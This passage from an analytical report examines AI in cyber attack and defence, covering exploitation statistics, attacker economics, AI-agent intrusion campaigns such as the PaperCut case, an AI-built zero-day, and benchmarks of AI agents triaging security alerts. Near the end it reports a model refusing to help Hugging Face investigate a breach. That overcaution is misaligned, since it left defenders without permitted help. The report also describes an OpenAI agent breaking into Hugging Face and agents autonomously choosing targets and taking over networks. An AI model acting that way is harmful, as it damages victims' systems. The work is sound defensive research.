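Governments can also order organisations to patch faster. Since 2021 CISA has set deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in the KEV catalogue. The deadline for the cPanel flaw was 3 May 2026, five days after the company's notice. runZero describes a new directive, BOD 26-04, as a shift to ranking KEV flaws by risk, with remediation in three days.

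Most organisations now take far longer than three days. In the Qualys data, about two thirds of vulnerable machines were still unpatched a week after a flaw was listed in 2025. The evidence from earlier deadlines is discouraging but thin. In April 2024 CISA gave agencies seven days to fix a Cisco firewall flaw that spies had exploited. Tenable (2025) found that government organisations took 116 days on average. That average may include state, local and foreign governments, which CISA's deadlines do not bind, and a few very slow organisations could have raised it substantially.

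The Verizon and Qualys records end too early to show the effect of the three-day rule. Researchers could compare federal agencies with similar organisations outside the rule, before and after it took effect, using survival curves to account for flaws not yet patched. They would also need to track flaws without a short deadline, because if an agency's staff can install only so many updates a week, a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws makes the others wait longer. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on whether CISA ranks the flaws correctly and whether attackers turn to those it ranked low.

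## Attack records: how many attackers there are and what they want

Most published software flaws have no recorded attacks. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found signs of exploitation for about 6% of the 237,687 flaws it studied. The study tested the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a public model that estimates each day how likely attackers are to use each flaw. The security start-up Root Evidence (2026) found confirmed attacks on 3,769 (1.5%) of the 253,912 flaws published between 2018 and mid-July 2026.

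Cyentia counted any exploitation activity that a worldwide network of contributors observed, while Root Evidence relied on confirmed attacks in CISA's KEV catalogue and a longer list that VulnCheck keeps. Empirical Security (2026), the company that trains EPSS, says about one flaw in 40 is ever exploited. That would be about 8,000 of the 318,000 flaws it scores, well below the roughly 14,000 that Cyentia's 6% implies. The number of flaws that attackers have ever exploited can't fall over time, so these two figures must also be based on different definitions.

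Most of these few flaws are used against only a small share of organisations. For half of the exploited flaws, Cyentia saw attacks on no more than two in every 10,000 organisations. Fewer than 5% of the exploited flaws were used against more than one organisation in ten.

By November 2026, VulnCheck had found attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That looks low, but the sample is small and the flaws are new. VulnCheck (2026) reported that attackers had used 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. At that rate, one would expect attacks on four or five of the 442, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 18% of the time. In a larger sample, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI (1.3%), close to the rate for flaws in general. So far, flaws found with AI seem about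 as likely to attract attackers as any others.

### Why the counts run low

All these shares are minimums, because an attack is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it to a particular flaw and reports it. Anyone relying on a single source would have missed most of the 495 attacked flaws that Garrity added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026. The first reports of those attacks came from 79 sources. VulnCheck's own decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

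Attackers may also use a flaw long after it is published. According to Cyentia, 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws that are more than ten years old, whereas most of the flaws credited to Anthropic had been public for only a few months. A study based on CVE records would also leave out public flaws that have no such record. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these on 5 October 2026.

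These gaps are too small to explain the whole pattern. Even if the records missed four out of every five flaws that attackers use, the share of flaws used in attacks would rise from Root Evidence's 1.5% to about 7%, and more than nine in ten would still be unused.

### Why attackers leave most flaws alone

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain a similar gap: many internet users have poor security, but most come to no harm each year. They argue that someone who attacks people en masse has to make a profit on average across all targets, including those where the attack fails. In their view, such an attacker's problem isn't described by the idea, often repeated by security experts, that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers'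 dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) argues that attackers have to find suitable victims and turn access into money, as well as break in. Some attacks, such as spam, take little more effort to aim at a million people than at a thousand, but they are easy to notice and attract competitors. Most other attacks take some effort for each target, so the attacker has to choose targets well.

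Choosing targets is difficult when profitable ones are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must then find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). For comparison, Herley cites mammogram figures in which a positive result is about 14.5 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without it.

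Attackers also struggle to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money, and the supply of accomplices limits theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

This helps to explain why a flaw's technical severity is a poor guide to whether anyone will attack it. Cisco Talos (2026) looked at about 3,700 flaws with severity scores of nine or more out of ten and found that 95% of them had a less than 5% chance of exploitation according to EPSS, a model that predicts attacks rather than counting them.

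Herley's figures for criminal income are out of date. Herley mentioned ransomware as one possible strategy, but criminals now use it routinely to extort money from whole organisations, without needing a buyer or a reversible bank transfer. AI matters more for the cost of attacking, as Zhuo and colleagues argued. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researching and attacking a small firm takes $100 of a criminal's time, and that one firm in 100 pays a $5,000 ransom. The average income is $50 per firm, so the criminal would lose $50 on each and doesn't attack. If an AI agent does the same work for $10, the criminal makes $40 per firm. Thousands of firms would have become worth attacking, but the exploit score would be the same in both cases.

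Cheaper attacks would make less difference where collecting the money is the bottleneck, as in Herley's account of bank fraud. An AI agent can steal passwords faster and still not find more people to launder the proceeds.

### Attackers who value one target highly

The economic argument works less well for spies and saboteurs. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that an attacker who works on each target separately needs value that is both visible and concentrated in a few targets. A foreign ministry or a weapons plant meets both conditions. Spies and saboteurs also avoid the difficulty of turning access into cash, because their gain need not be money. Stuxnet, for example, was a very expensive operation against a single plant. A defender facing attackers like these does have to worry about the weakest link.

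Motive also affects which defences help. Good backups can deprive a ransomware gang of its income, but they don't help against a spy who copies a ministry's letters.

Google tries to identify who is behind the zero-days it tracks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 zero-days from 2025. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, than to traditional state espionage groups. The table gives the totals for all zero-days and for two groups of attackers.

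| Zero-days | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| China-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Criminals account for a small part of the total, which fits the economic argument, since a zero-day is expensive and an old flaw is often good enough for theft. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, but the yearly numbers are too small to establish a trend, and Google can't attribute every case.

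A count of flaws is also a poor measure of harm. Breaking into a modern phone can take a chain of three or more flaws, so an attack on a single victim can add several to a surveillance vendor's total. By contrast, criminals using the name CL0P used one or two zero-days to steal data from Oracle's business software, then sent extortion emails to executives at many organisations. Criminals might well come first in a ranking by number of victims.

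The number of attackers also depends on how many people can get exploits from others. Surveillance vendors supply exploits to many customers, and Charrier and colleagues think China-linked groups have become better at sharing them with each other. In July 2025, a criminal group used a zero-day in the file-archiving program WinRAR during the same period as other attackers, apparently including a group that engages in both crime and espionage. If AI helps one skilled team write an exploit, it may also benefit many people who could not have written it even with AI.

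### More attackers, or more reach for each

AI could let less skilled people become attackers, or it could let existing attackers reach more targets. Both would lead to more attacks, but they require different responses. Arresting one attacker could prevent hundreds of break-ins if that person is responsible for many of them, but it would make little difference if the break-ins are spread across several hundred people.

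The PaperCut campaign of August and September 2026 is the clearest example of greater reach. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers through a network of decoys, had been tracking one of the attacker's servers since July. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. Four days later the attacker, who was probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the old and new versions of the program, compared them and used AI to develop exploits. On 1 September hundreds of AI agents began the main campaign, breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By the end of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 systems. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries.

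| How far the agents got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Collected secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Gained administrator control of the whole network | 12 | 3% |

An exploit score corresponds roughly to the first row. The fall to 3% is partly due to the victims' defences, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still help against AI agents. But the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins. Where the agents did gain full control, it took them between five minutes and about two and a half hours, so the final number could have been much higher.

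GreyNoise describes the attacker as one "actor", which could mean a person or a group. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered files in which an AI assistant kept notes on its work for a "user", who at one point interrupted a long scan, so somebody was supervising. The attacker was probably not a beginner, because the agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid that dated from earlier campaigns. AI seems to have extended an existing attacker's reach but reduced their control, since by GreyNoise's figures 20 of the 440 victims were in countries on that list.

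The campaign doesn't show how much of this reach came from AI. Criminals used ordinary scripts to attack large numbers of websites long before 2026, and nobody knows how many PaperCut servers this attacker would have reached with such scripts alone. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access or use it for theft or ransomware.

In another case from the summer of 2026, an AI agent chose its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) recounts an analysis by Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team. After a single instruction from its operator, the agent found only 84 live installations of the program it was attacking and estimated that probably none were exploitable. It then compared how widely ten product families were installed and picked a more promising one. Florêncio and Herley attribute the same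 reasoning to mass attackers, but here the agent did it without a person.

Spies can use the same technology to work harder on a few chosen targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attacker, probably linked to China, who used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) covers an earlier case of spying with AI. An agent that makes mass theft profitable may also make espionage more thorough, but a count of victims would show only the first effect.

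### Google's AI-built zero-day

The same Google report, from May 2026, describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Several well-known cybercriminals had planned to use it on a large scale. The exploit bypassed the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them.

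Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the script, which contained long textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. But the flaw was of a type that language models are good at finding. The developers had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted the rules' purpose, and an error like that doesn't cause the crashes that older tools look for.

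Google analyst John Hultquist told SiliconANGLE that there are probably many more such zero-days than Google can trace to AI. That is plausible, because an attacker can easily delete the explanations. But Google also reports that attackers mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

### Many more flaws, about as many attacked

Up to mid-2026, attackers were not using many more flaws than before, as one might expect them to if AI had already produced a wave of new attackers. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40 in the second quarter, while disclosures of severe flaws doubled from a year earlier to 8,539. Root Evidence also found no broad acceleration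 in attacks.

The share of flaws that attackers use has fallen mainly because people are publishing many more flaws. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted severe flaws reported by 21 major software organisations and found that the June 2026 total was more than 3.5 times the record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Garrity's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, but the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% in the last six months of that period.

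These counts would also not show an increase in the number of systems attacked through each flaw. The agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into 440 systems, but the campaign adds two flaws to the total, the same as if they had broken into four. The data from Garrity, Rapid7 and Root Evidence also end before the campaign. In the autumn, Empirical Security still found that the number of exploited flaws had not kept pace with disclosures, which had more than tripled during the year. Root Evidence, Empirical Security and VulnCheck all sell help with deciding which flaws matter, so they have an interest in concluding that few flaws matter. Still, the number of attacked flaws has been fairly steady across several datasets, and the doubts are mostly about what that implies.

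None of these figures is a count of attackers. Researchers could find out whether AI is creating new attackers by following newcomers to criminal forums and checking whether they now carry out attacks that used to require years of experience.

### Counting defenders

Lohn noted that defenders outnumber attackers. Herley imagined two million cybercriminals and two billion internet users, or 1,000 users per attacker, and concluded that most users could never face a determined attacker of their own. AI agents weaken this argument because an attacker with hundreds of agents can work on hundreds of targets at once. A single actor attacked 395 organisations through PaperCut.

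Having more defenders helps most when one defender's work protects the others. After Google reported the login flaw, a single fix from the developers could protect everyone who installed it. Browsers offer some evidence that such shared work is effective. A few companies make nearly all browsers, which accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that the companies' security improvements are working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding. Meanwhile, the share of zero-days in business software and equipment reached a record 48%.

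Shared repairs are harder where thousands of small developers write the code. Website management systems such as WordPress, and their many add-ons, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws that Garrity counted in the first half of 2026. That share is partly due to better record-keeping, as security companies have been registering many more flaws in WordPress add-ons.

Each organisation also has to watch its own systems and deal with its own intruders. PaperCut's patch stopped new break-ins on servers that had it, but it didn't remove intruders or cancel stolen passwords. GreyNoise and its partners had to contact victims separately, and each victim then had to check its own network. A vendor pays once to write a fix that may serve millions of customers, but every organisation has to keep paying for its own monitoring.

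### What incident records miss

The records leave out attacks that nobody notices. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims, whereas spies try to stay hidden for years. State espionage groups favour routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, most of which can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. Charrier and colleagues therefore think their count of 14 zero-days in such devices is too low. The low overall share of attacked flaws is probably more accurate for mass attacks than for espionage.

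The evidence of AI use is similarly biased towards careless attackers. Google recognised AI use in its case from the explanations left in the code, and the PaperCut attacker used a server that GreyNoise was already watching. A more careful group might use AI just as much and leave no sign of it.

It can take longer to establish an attacker's motive than to confirm the attack. VulnCheck (2026) notes that evidence linking a flaw to ransomware tends to appear well after the first report of exploitation, so recent figures may understate the share of flaws that criminals use.

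Many attackers don't need a software flaw. According to Tenable, Verizon's researchers found that 31% of breaches began with one. Exploit and patch scores don't cover the more than two thirds that began some other way.

Finally, there is no record of attacks that people considered and decided against. A flaw may go unused because no attacker knows of it, because the likely victims have installed the fix, or because using it wouldn't be profitable. Cheaper AI agents would add little risk to systems that already have the fix, but they could quickly make unprofitable flaws worth attacking.

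## Detection studies: what it costs to notice an attack

Incident records exist only because somebody noticed the attack, and paired tests rarely measure the ability to notice one. In the "detect" tasks described earlier, an agent searches unchanging code for a flaw and can assume there is one to find. A defender has to pick out an intruder's actions from the records of a running network. Legitimate users generate almost all of that activity, and most of the effort of detection comes from false alarms.

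### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about ten real alerts and 1,000 false ones, so under 1% of the alerts are real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all takes about 168 hours of work a day, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

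The base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, is only one in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when attacks are this rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness. In the example, catching all ten malicious events instead of 99% of them would make almost no difference. Cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about 20 alerts a day, half of them real, which would take just over three hours to review.

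Axelsson reached the same target false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for a small network with two intrusions a day, each leaving ten malicious records among a million. At that rate, 58% of alerts would be real if the detector caught 70% of the malicious records. Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

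The example makes detection look harder than it is in one respect, because it treats every event separately. Intruders usually leave several traces, so a defender can wait to see whether more alerts follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies as a response to the base-rate problem. But waiting has become riskier, because some of the AI agents in the PaperCut campaign took over a whole network within five minutes.

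### Alerts in a working operations centre

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, seldom share their data. However, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115.6 million network alerts from April 2018 to July 2022 at a US supercomputing centre with over 17,000 users and a security team of nine.

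In the later part of this period, from December 2020, the monitoring software raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system blocked the senders of 45% of them, which left about 13,800 a day for people to handle. At ten minutes each, those would take 2,300 hours a day, but nine people on eight-hour shifts have only 72 hours. The team can't have investigated most of them individually.

Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from this later period by cause:

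| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Activity that matched a rule but had a legitimate reason | 48.9% |
| Failed attacks | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The last row contains only 1,114 alerts, and 1,101 of them seem to have come from one intrusion. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password, which set off no alert. Two minutes later the attacker began using the server to scan other computers and guess passwords, and the server set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 for a machine over four hours. Even so, an analyst did not recognise the attack and cut off the server until 07:11, three and a half hours after the break-in.

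An attacker who had done nothing conspicuous after breaking in would have been much harder to spot. Four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years did not appear in the network alerts. Security software on the machines themselves may have detected them, but Yang and colleagues had no access to those alerts. The centre also keeps its network unusually open for outside researchers, so a bank's figures could be quite different.

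Interviews suggest that legitimate activity commonly causes a large share of alerts elsewhere too. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The interviewees attributed most of these to "benign triggers", such as an alert about outdated software that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. The sample was small and not random, and the 99% in the title is not a measured rate. But benign triggers matter for AI because a model needs information about what the organisation permits, as well as the alert itself, to recognise them.

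Alahmadi and colleagues describe how a $1.6 million detection tool at the US retailer Target found malware that thieves were using to steal card details in 2013. A team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had switched that feature off. Most operations centres avoid automating responses because a mistake could interrupt the business.

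In a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, teams also reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day and being unable to deal with 67% of them, according to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026). Vectra sells detection software, and its figures come from the teams' own reports, whereas Yang and colleagues counted logged alerts.

### How long intruders stay unnoticed

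The usual measure of detection speed is dwell time, the number of days from a break-in to its discovery. In Mandiant's investigations, median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to attackers who stayed hidden longer, often in routers and other edge devices.

A single median dwell time combines the quick attacks of criminals with the long stays of spies that Kutscher describes. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment, which ends the dwell time, so the median can fall because criminals work faster, even if defenders are no better at noticing them.

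The supercomputing centre noticed 66% of the successful attacks against it on the day they began, according to incident reports going back to 2002. This is consistent with Mandiant's figure because the centre recorded every successful attack that it knew of, including very noisy ones, while organisations tend to call in Mandiant for serious cases. Among 28 attacks with usable dates, the investigation after detection took 53 days on average, and most attacks needed at least two analysts.

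More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most of the attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. Monday was the most common day for discoveries. An AI agent could therefore shorten dwell time by reading alerts overnight, even if it were worse than a good analyst.

### AI agents as investigators

Agents' test scores depend heavily on how much they know at the start. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models the logs from two recorded incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and asked 31 questions about them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. It also earned 50.0% without the logs, so it had probably seen some of the answers in training, as the dataset is old and public. GPT-5.6 Terra's result is more convincing because it earned 92.1% with the logs and 18.4% without them. But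 every question revealed that an attack had happened and what to look for.

An analyst normally starts with an alert that may be a false alarm. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through real monitoring software and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. For each alert, the agent searched the surrounding records, then dismissed the alert or passed it to a person. Five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

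Of the first five designs, the simplest did best. Two others reviewed their own decisions, which made them worse. In one case, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79. Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent in which one part proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. This agent requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, and it missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. The small open model Qwen3.5 9B did almost as well in the same design, so the weak results of the first five were not simply due to a weak model.

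The new design may do less well on other alerts, because the researchers based it on failures they had seen on the same ones. Almost all the attack alerts came from noisy scanning of a website, and only two came from an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine. The main difficulty in applying the result, though, is that attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the test, compared with about 0.01% at the supercomputing centre.

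The published scores imply that the new agent passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. If it had the same error rates at the supercomputing centre, which receives 13,800 alerts a day, it would pass on about 160 false alerts and an average of two real ones each day. Only about 1% of the alerts it passed on there would be real, compared with about 95% in the test. The agent would still reduce the analysts' work from 2,300 hours a day to about 27, which a team of nine could manage.

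Two other tests give agents less help. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents investigate attacks by skilled, persistent intruders, starting from unverified leads and working with different amounts of logging. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives agents 75,000 to 135,000 raw log records with no question or alert, and requires them to report the exact time of every malicious event.

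| Test | What the agent starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Questions about a known incident | Best model earned 93.9% of points |
| Tsegai and colleagues | One alert, real or false | Common designs caught 30–60% of attack alerts, the new design 97% |
| Wang and colleagues | An unverified lead | Models found enough evidence for 44.3% of recoverable attack actions on average |
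| Chona and colleagues | Raw logs | Best model flagged 3.8% of malicious events |

The tests use different models and scoring rules, so the table can't show how much of the decline is due to the missing hints. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 3.8% may also understate how useful the models would be in practice, because a defender does not need to find every trace, and one good lead can be enough to begin an investigation. Chona and colleagues work for Simbian, which sells AI tools for operations centres. SecurityBrief quotes Simbian's claim of 95% accuracy in customers' networks when the models have extra software and outside information. That figure means little without the base rate, since a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.999% accurate in the example of a million events.

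Analysts seem to use models as assistants. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes a long-term study by Singh and colleagues in a live operations centre. Analysts there used language models to make sense of alerts and gather context, but not to make the final decision.

### Is attack easier to automate because success is easier to check?

An attacking agent can usually tell quickly whether an exploit worked, because success lets it run commands or read files that it couldn't before. It can keep trying until that happens, and developers can use the same signal to train it. A defending agent that finds nothing can't tell whether the network is safe or the intruder is well hidden. Simbian makes a similar argument, describing defence as reasoning from noisy, partial evidence and attack as acting on a known target. If this is right, AI will improve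 faster at attacking than at monitoring.

Tsegai and colleagues found that when an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. One design dismissed 98.6% of them after empty searches, compared with 30.3% when a search returned something. The agents treated an empty search as evidence of safety, although it shows only that this particular search found nothing. Because most alerts are harmless, this habit usually gave the right answer, so it is hard to notice in an overall accuracy score.

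The evidence from spending is weaker. If attackers can check their work more easily, extra attempts should help them more. Kassianik and colleagues compared each model's score at $0.80 per task with its score at the full budget:

| Model | Gain on attack tasks | Gain on investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 points | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

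The results for the first two models fit the argument, but those for GPT-5.5 do not. Opus also had little room to improve, because it had already earned 91.3% of the investigation points for $0.80. The results for a fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, are inconclusive because its attack budget was too small to show a gain.

Defenders can also create tests with results that are easy to check. They can stage an attack on their own network, or insert a recorded attack into ordinary logs, as Chona and colleagues did, and see whether the agent finds it. These tests give developers a clear training signal, but only for attacks they already know about. Axelsson described an early US evaluation in which detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors.

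The strongest reply is that attackers face uncertainty too. An intruder can easily confirm that they have got into a machine, but while they look for valuable data to copy, they can't easily tell whether somebody is watching or whether the machine is a decoy. A mistake can end the intrusion. The attacker at the supercomputing centre scanned so noisily that they lost the server within hours, and the team then closed off outside access to the same database software on other servers.

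Even a weak detector can make a long intrusion risky. Suppose an intruder needs 100 actions to reach the data, and each has a 2% chance of setting off an alert that leads the defenders to cut off access. If the chances are independent, the intruder finishes 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100). Halving the risk per action raises that to 37%, but the quieter methods will probably take longer. The defenders lose this advantage if their analysts are too busy with false alarms to read the alert.

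*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) concludes that AI agents favour attackers in the short term, because attacks are getting cheaper while defenders already struggle to patch systems and expel intruders. Attackers gain a further advantage from being able to check easily whether an attack worked, when the intrusion is short or they have many other targets. This helps them much less when they have to stay hidden for months without losing access.

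### What a paired test would have to record

To measure this side of defence, researchers would have to run the defending agent on ordinary days as well as during attacks, and report false alarms per day. A percentage from a test in which attacks cause a fifth of the alerts doesn't apply to a real network without adjustment. They should also report how many alerts the agent left undecided, which *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the uninvestigated rate.

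The test would need to count the time that people spend on the agent's output. Researchers rarely do this. *After the Breach* (2024) reviewed 11 research systems for analysing attacks and found that only one took analysts' time into account. Kassianik and colleagues also leave it out of their costs. A 50-cent investigation by an agent is expensive if someone has to spend an hour checking the report.

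Measurements of a defender's performance should also include model refusals. Happe and colleagues report that after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's preferred model, an Anthropic Opus model, refused to help investigate because of its security safeguards. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model. The safeguards delayed a defender during a real incident.

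For each attack, the researchers should record when the defender noticed it, when the attacker lost access and what the attacker had taken by then. They should also count any disruption to legitimate users in between.

Finally, the test must make the attacker lose something when noticed. It could end the attacker's run, or give the defenders a fix for the exploit before the next run. Researchers could run the same contest with a small penalty, to represent a criminal with hundreds of other targets, and with a large one, to represent a spy who has spent a year getting into a single ministry. Even with the same models and network, an attacker trying to avoid the larger penalty would have to work more slowly and might give up.

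## Surveys and organisational studies: which defenders adopt AI tools

AI tools for patching and detection protect only the organisations that run them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most writing on the offence-defence balance takes the defender's effort for granted. That assumption fits firms like Google, which have large security teams and spend more when threats grow. But many other firms are "trailing-edge organisations", with old software, few security staff and slow patching. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy investment by both sides eventually favours the defender. A trailing-edge organisation may never reach that level of investment, because it keeps spending little while attackers do more.

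### When neglect looks sensible

Murphy and Stone suggest that some of these organisations neglect security because they expect attacks to cost them less than prevention would. As an invented example, suppose a break-in would cost a small firm $500,000, and better security costs $20,000 a year and prevents 80% of break-ins. If the firm has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the security saves it $4,000 a year on average and isn't worth buying. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 10%, the saving rises to $40,000 and the security becomes worth buying.

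Murphy and Stone expect the chance of an attack to rise because attackers have so far had plenty of vulnerable targets but too few skilled people. AI agents can do much of the work and coach beginners. They may also make attackers harder to trace, since investigators rely on human habits such as reused tools and working hours.

The firm's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a break-in would cost its customers another $3 million, the security would prevent $28,000 of expected harm a year even at the original 1%. It would have been worth buying from the start for the firm and its customers combined, but not for the firm alone.

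Murphy and Stone have good evidence that neglect is common. They cite a 2025 UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They have much less evidence about why businesses neglect security. They call the cost calculation "a plausible explanation", and none of these figures measure what managers believed about their chances of being attacked.

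Their main case, the credit agency Equifax, fits the explanation poorly. In 2017 Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans through a flaw that Equifax had patched elsewhere but missed on one old application. An audit years earlier had found eight problems with the company's patching and recommended automatic tools and a full inventory of its systems. Equifax knew about the danger but had split responsibility for security between two executives and had not finished the repairs. A higher chance of attack would not necessarily have sped up those repairs, and Equifax was already a large and obvious target.

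The other case is the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which spread automatically to machines that still lacked a patch released two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its creators collected only about $250,000. Both cases are strong evidence that slow patching is dangerous, but neither shows that small organisations have been safe because attacking them was unprofitable.

The prediction that AI will bring many more attacks on small organisations is also an inference. The PaperCut campaign a year later fits it, but a better test would compare the size of victim organisations before and after attackers began using agents.

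### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of AI adoption give very different answers depending on whom they ask and what they count as adoption.

| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, published January 2026 | 804 leaders and experts in 92 countries | Organisations that have adopted AI for cybersecurity | 77% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU firms with at least ten staff | Firms that use any AI | 20% |
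| Eurostat, 2021 | 148,000 EU firms with at least ten staff | Firms that use AI for IT security | About 2% |

The highest figure comes from *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), which the World Economic Forum wrote with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services. The most common uses of AI were detecting phishing (52%) and responding to intrusions and unusual activity (46%). According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the respondents were senior executives, academics, and cybersecurity leaders from civil society and the public sector. They are more likely than most people to work for organisations that take security seriously.

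Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys ordinary firms, most of them small. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports Eurostat's 2025 figures for the share of firms using AI, which range from 42.0% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. These figures include AI used for any purpose, so the share of firms knowingly using it for defence can't be higher.

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) also reports what firms used AI for in the 2021 survey. The survey's example of security use was "using machine learning for detecting and preventing cyber-attacks". Only 8% of firms used any AI, and 24% of those used it for security, which gives the 2% in the table. The same calculation gives about 11% for large firms and 1% for small ones. The figures predate today's language models, so only the gap between large and small firms is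 still of interest.

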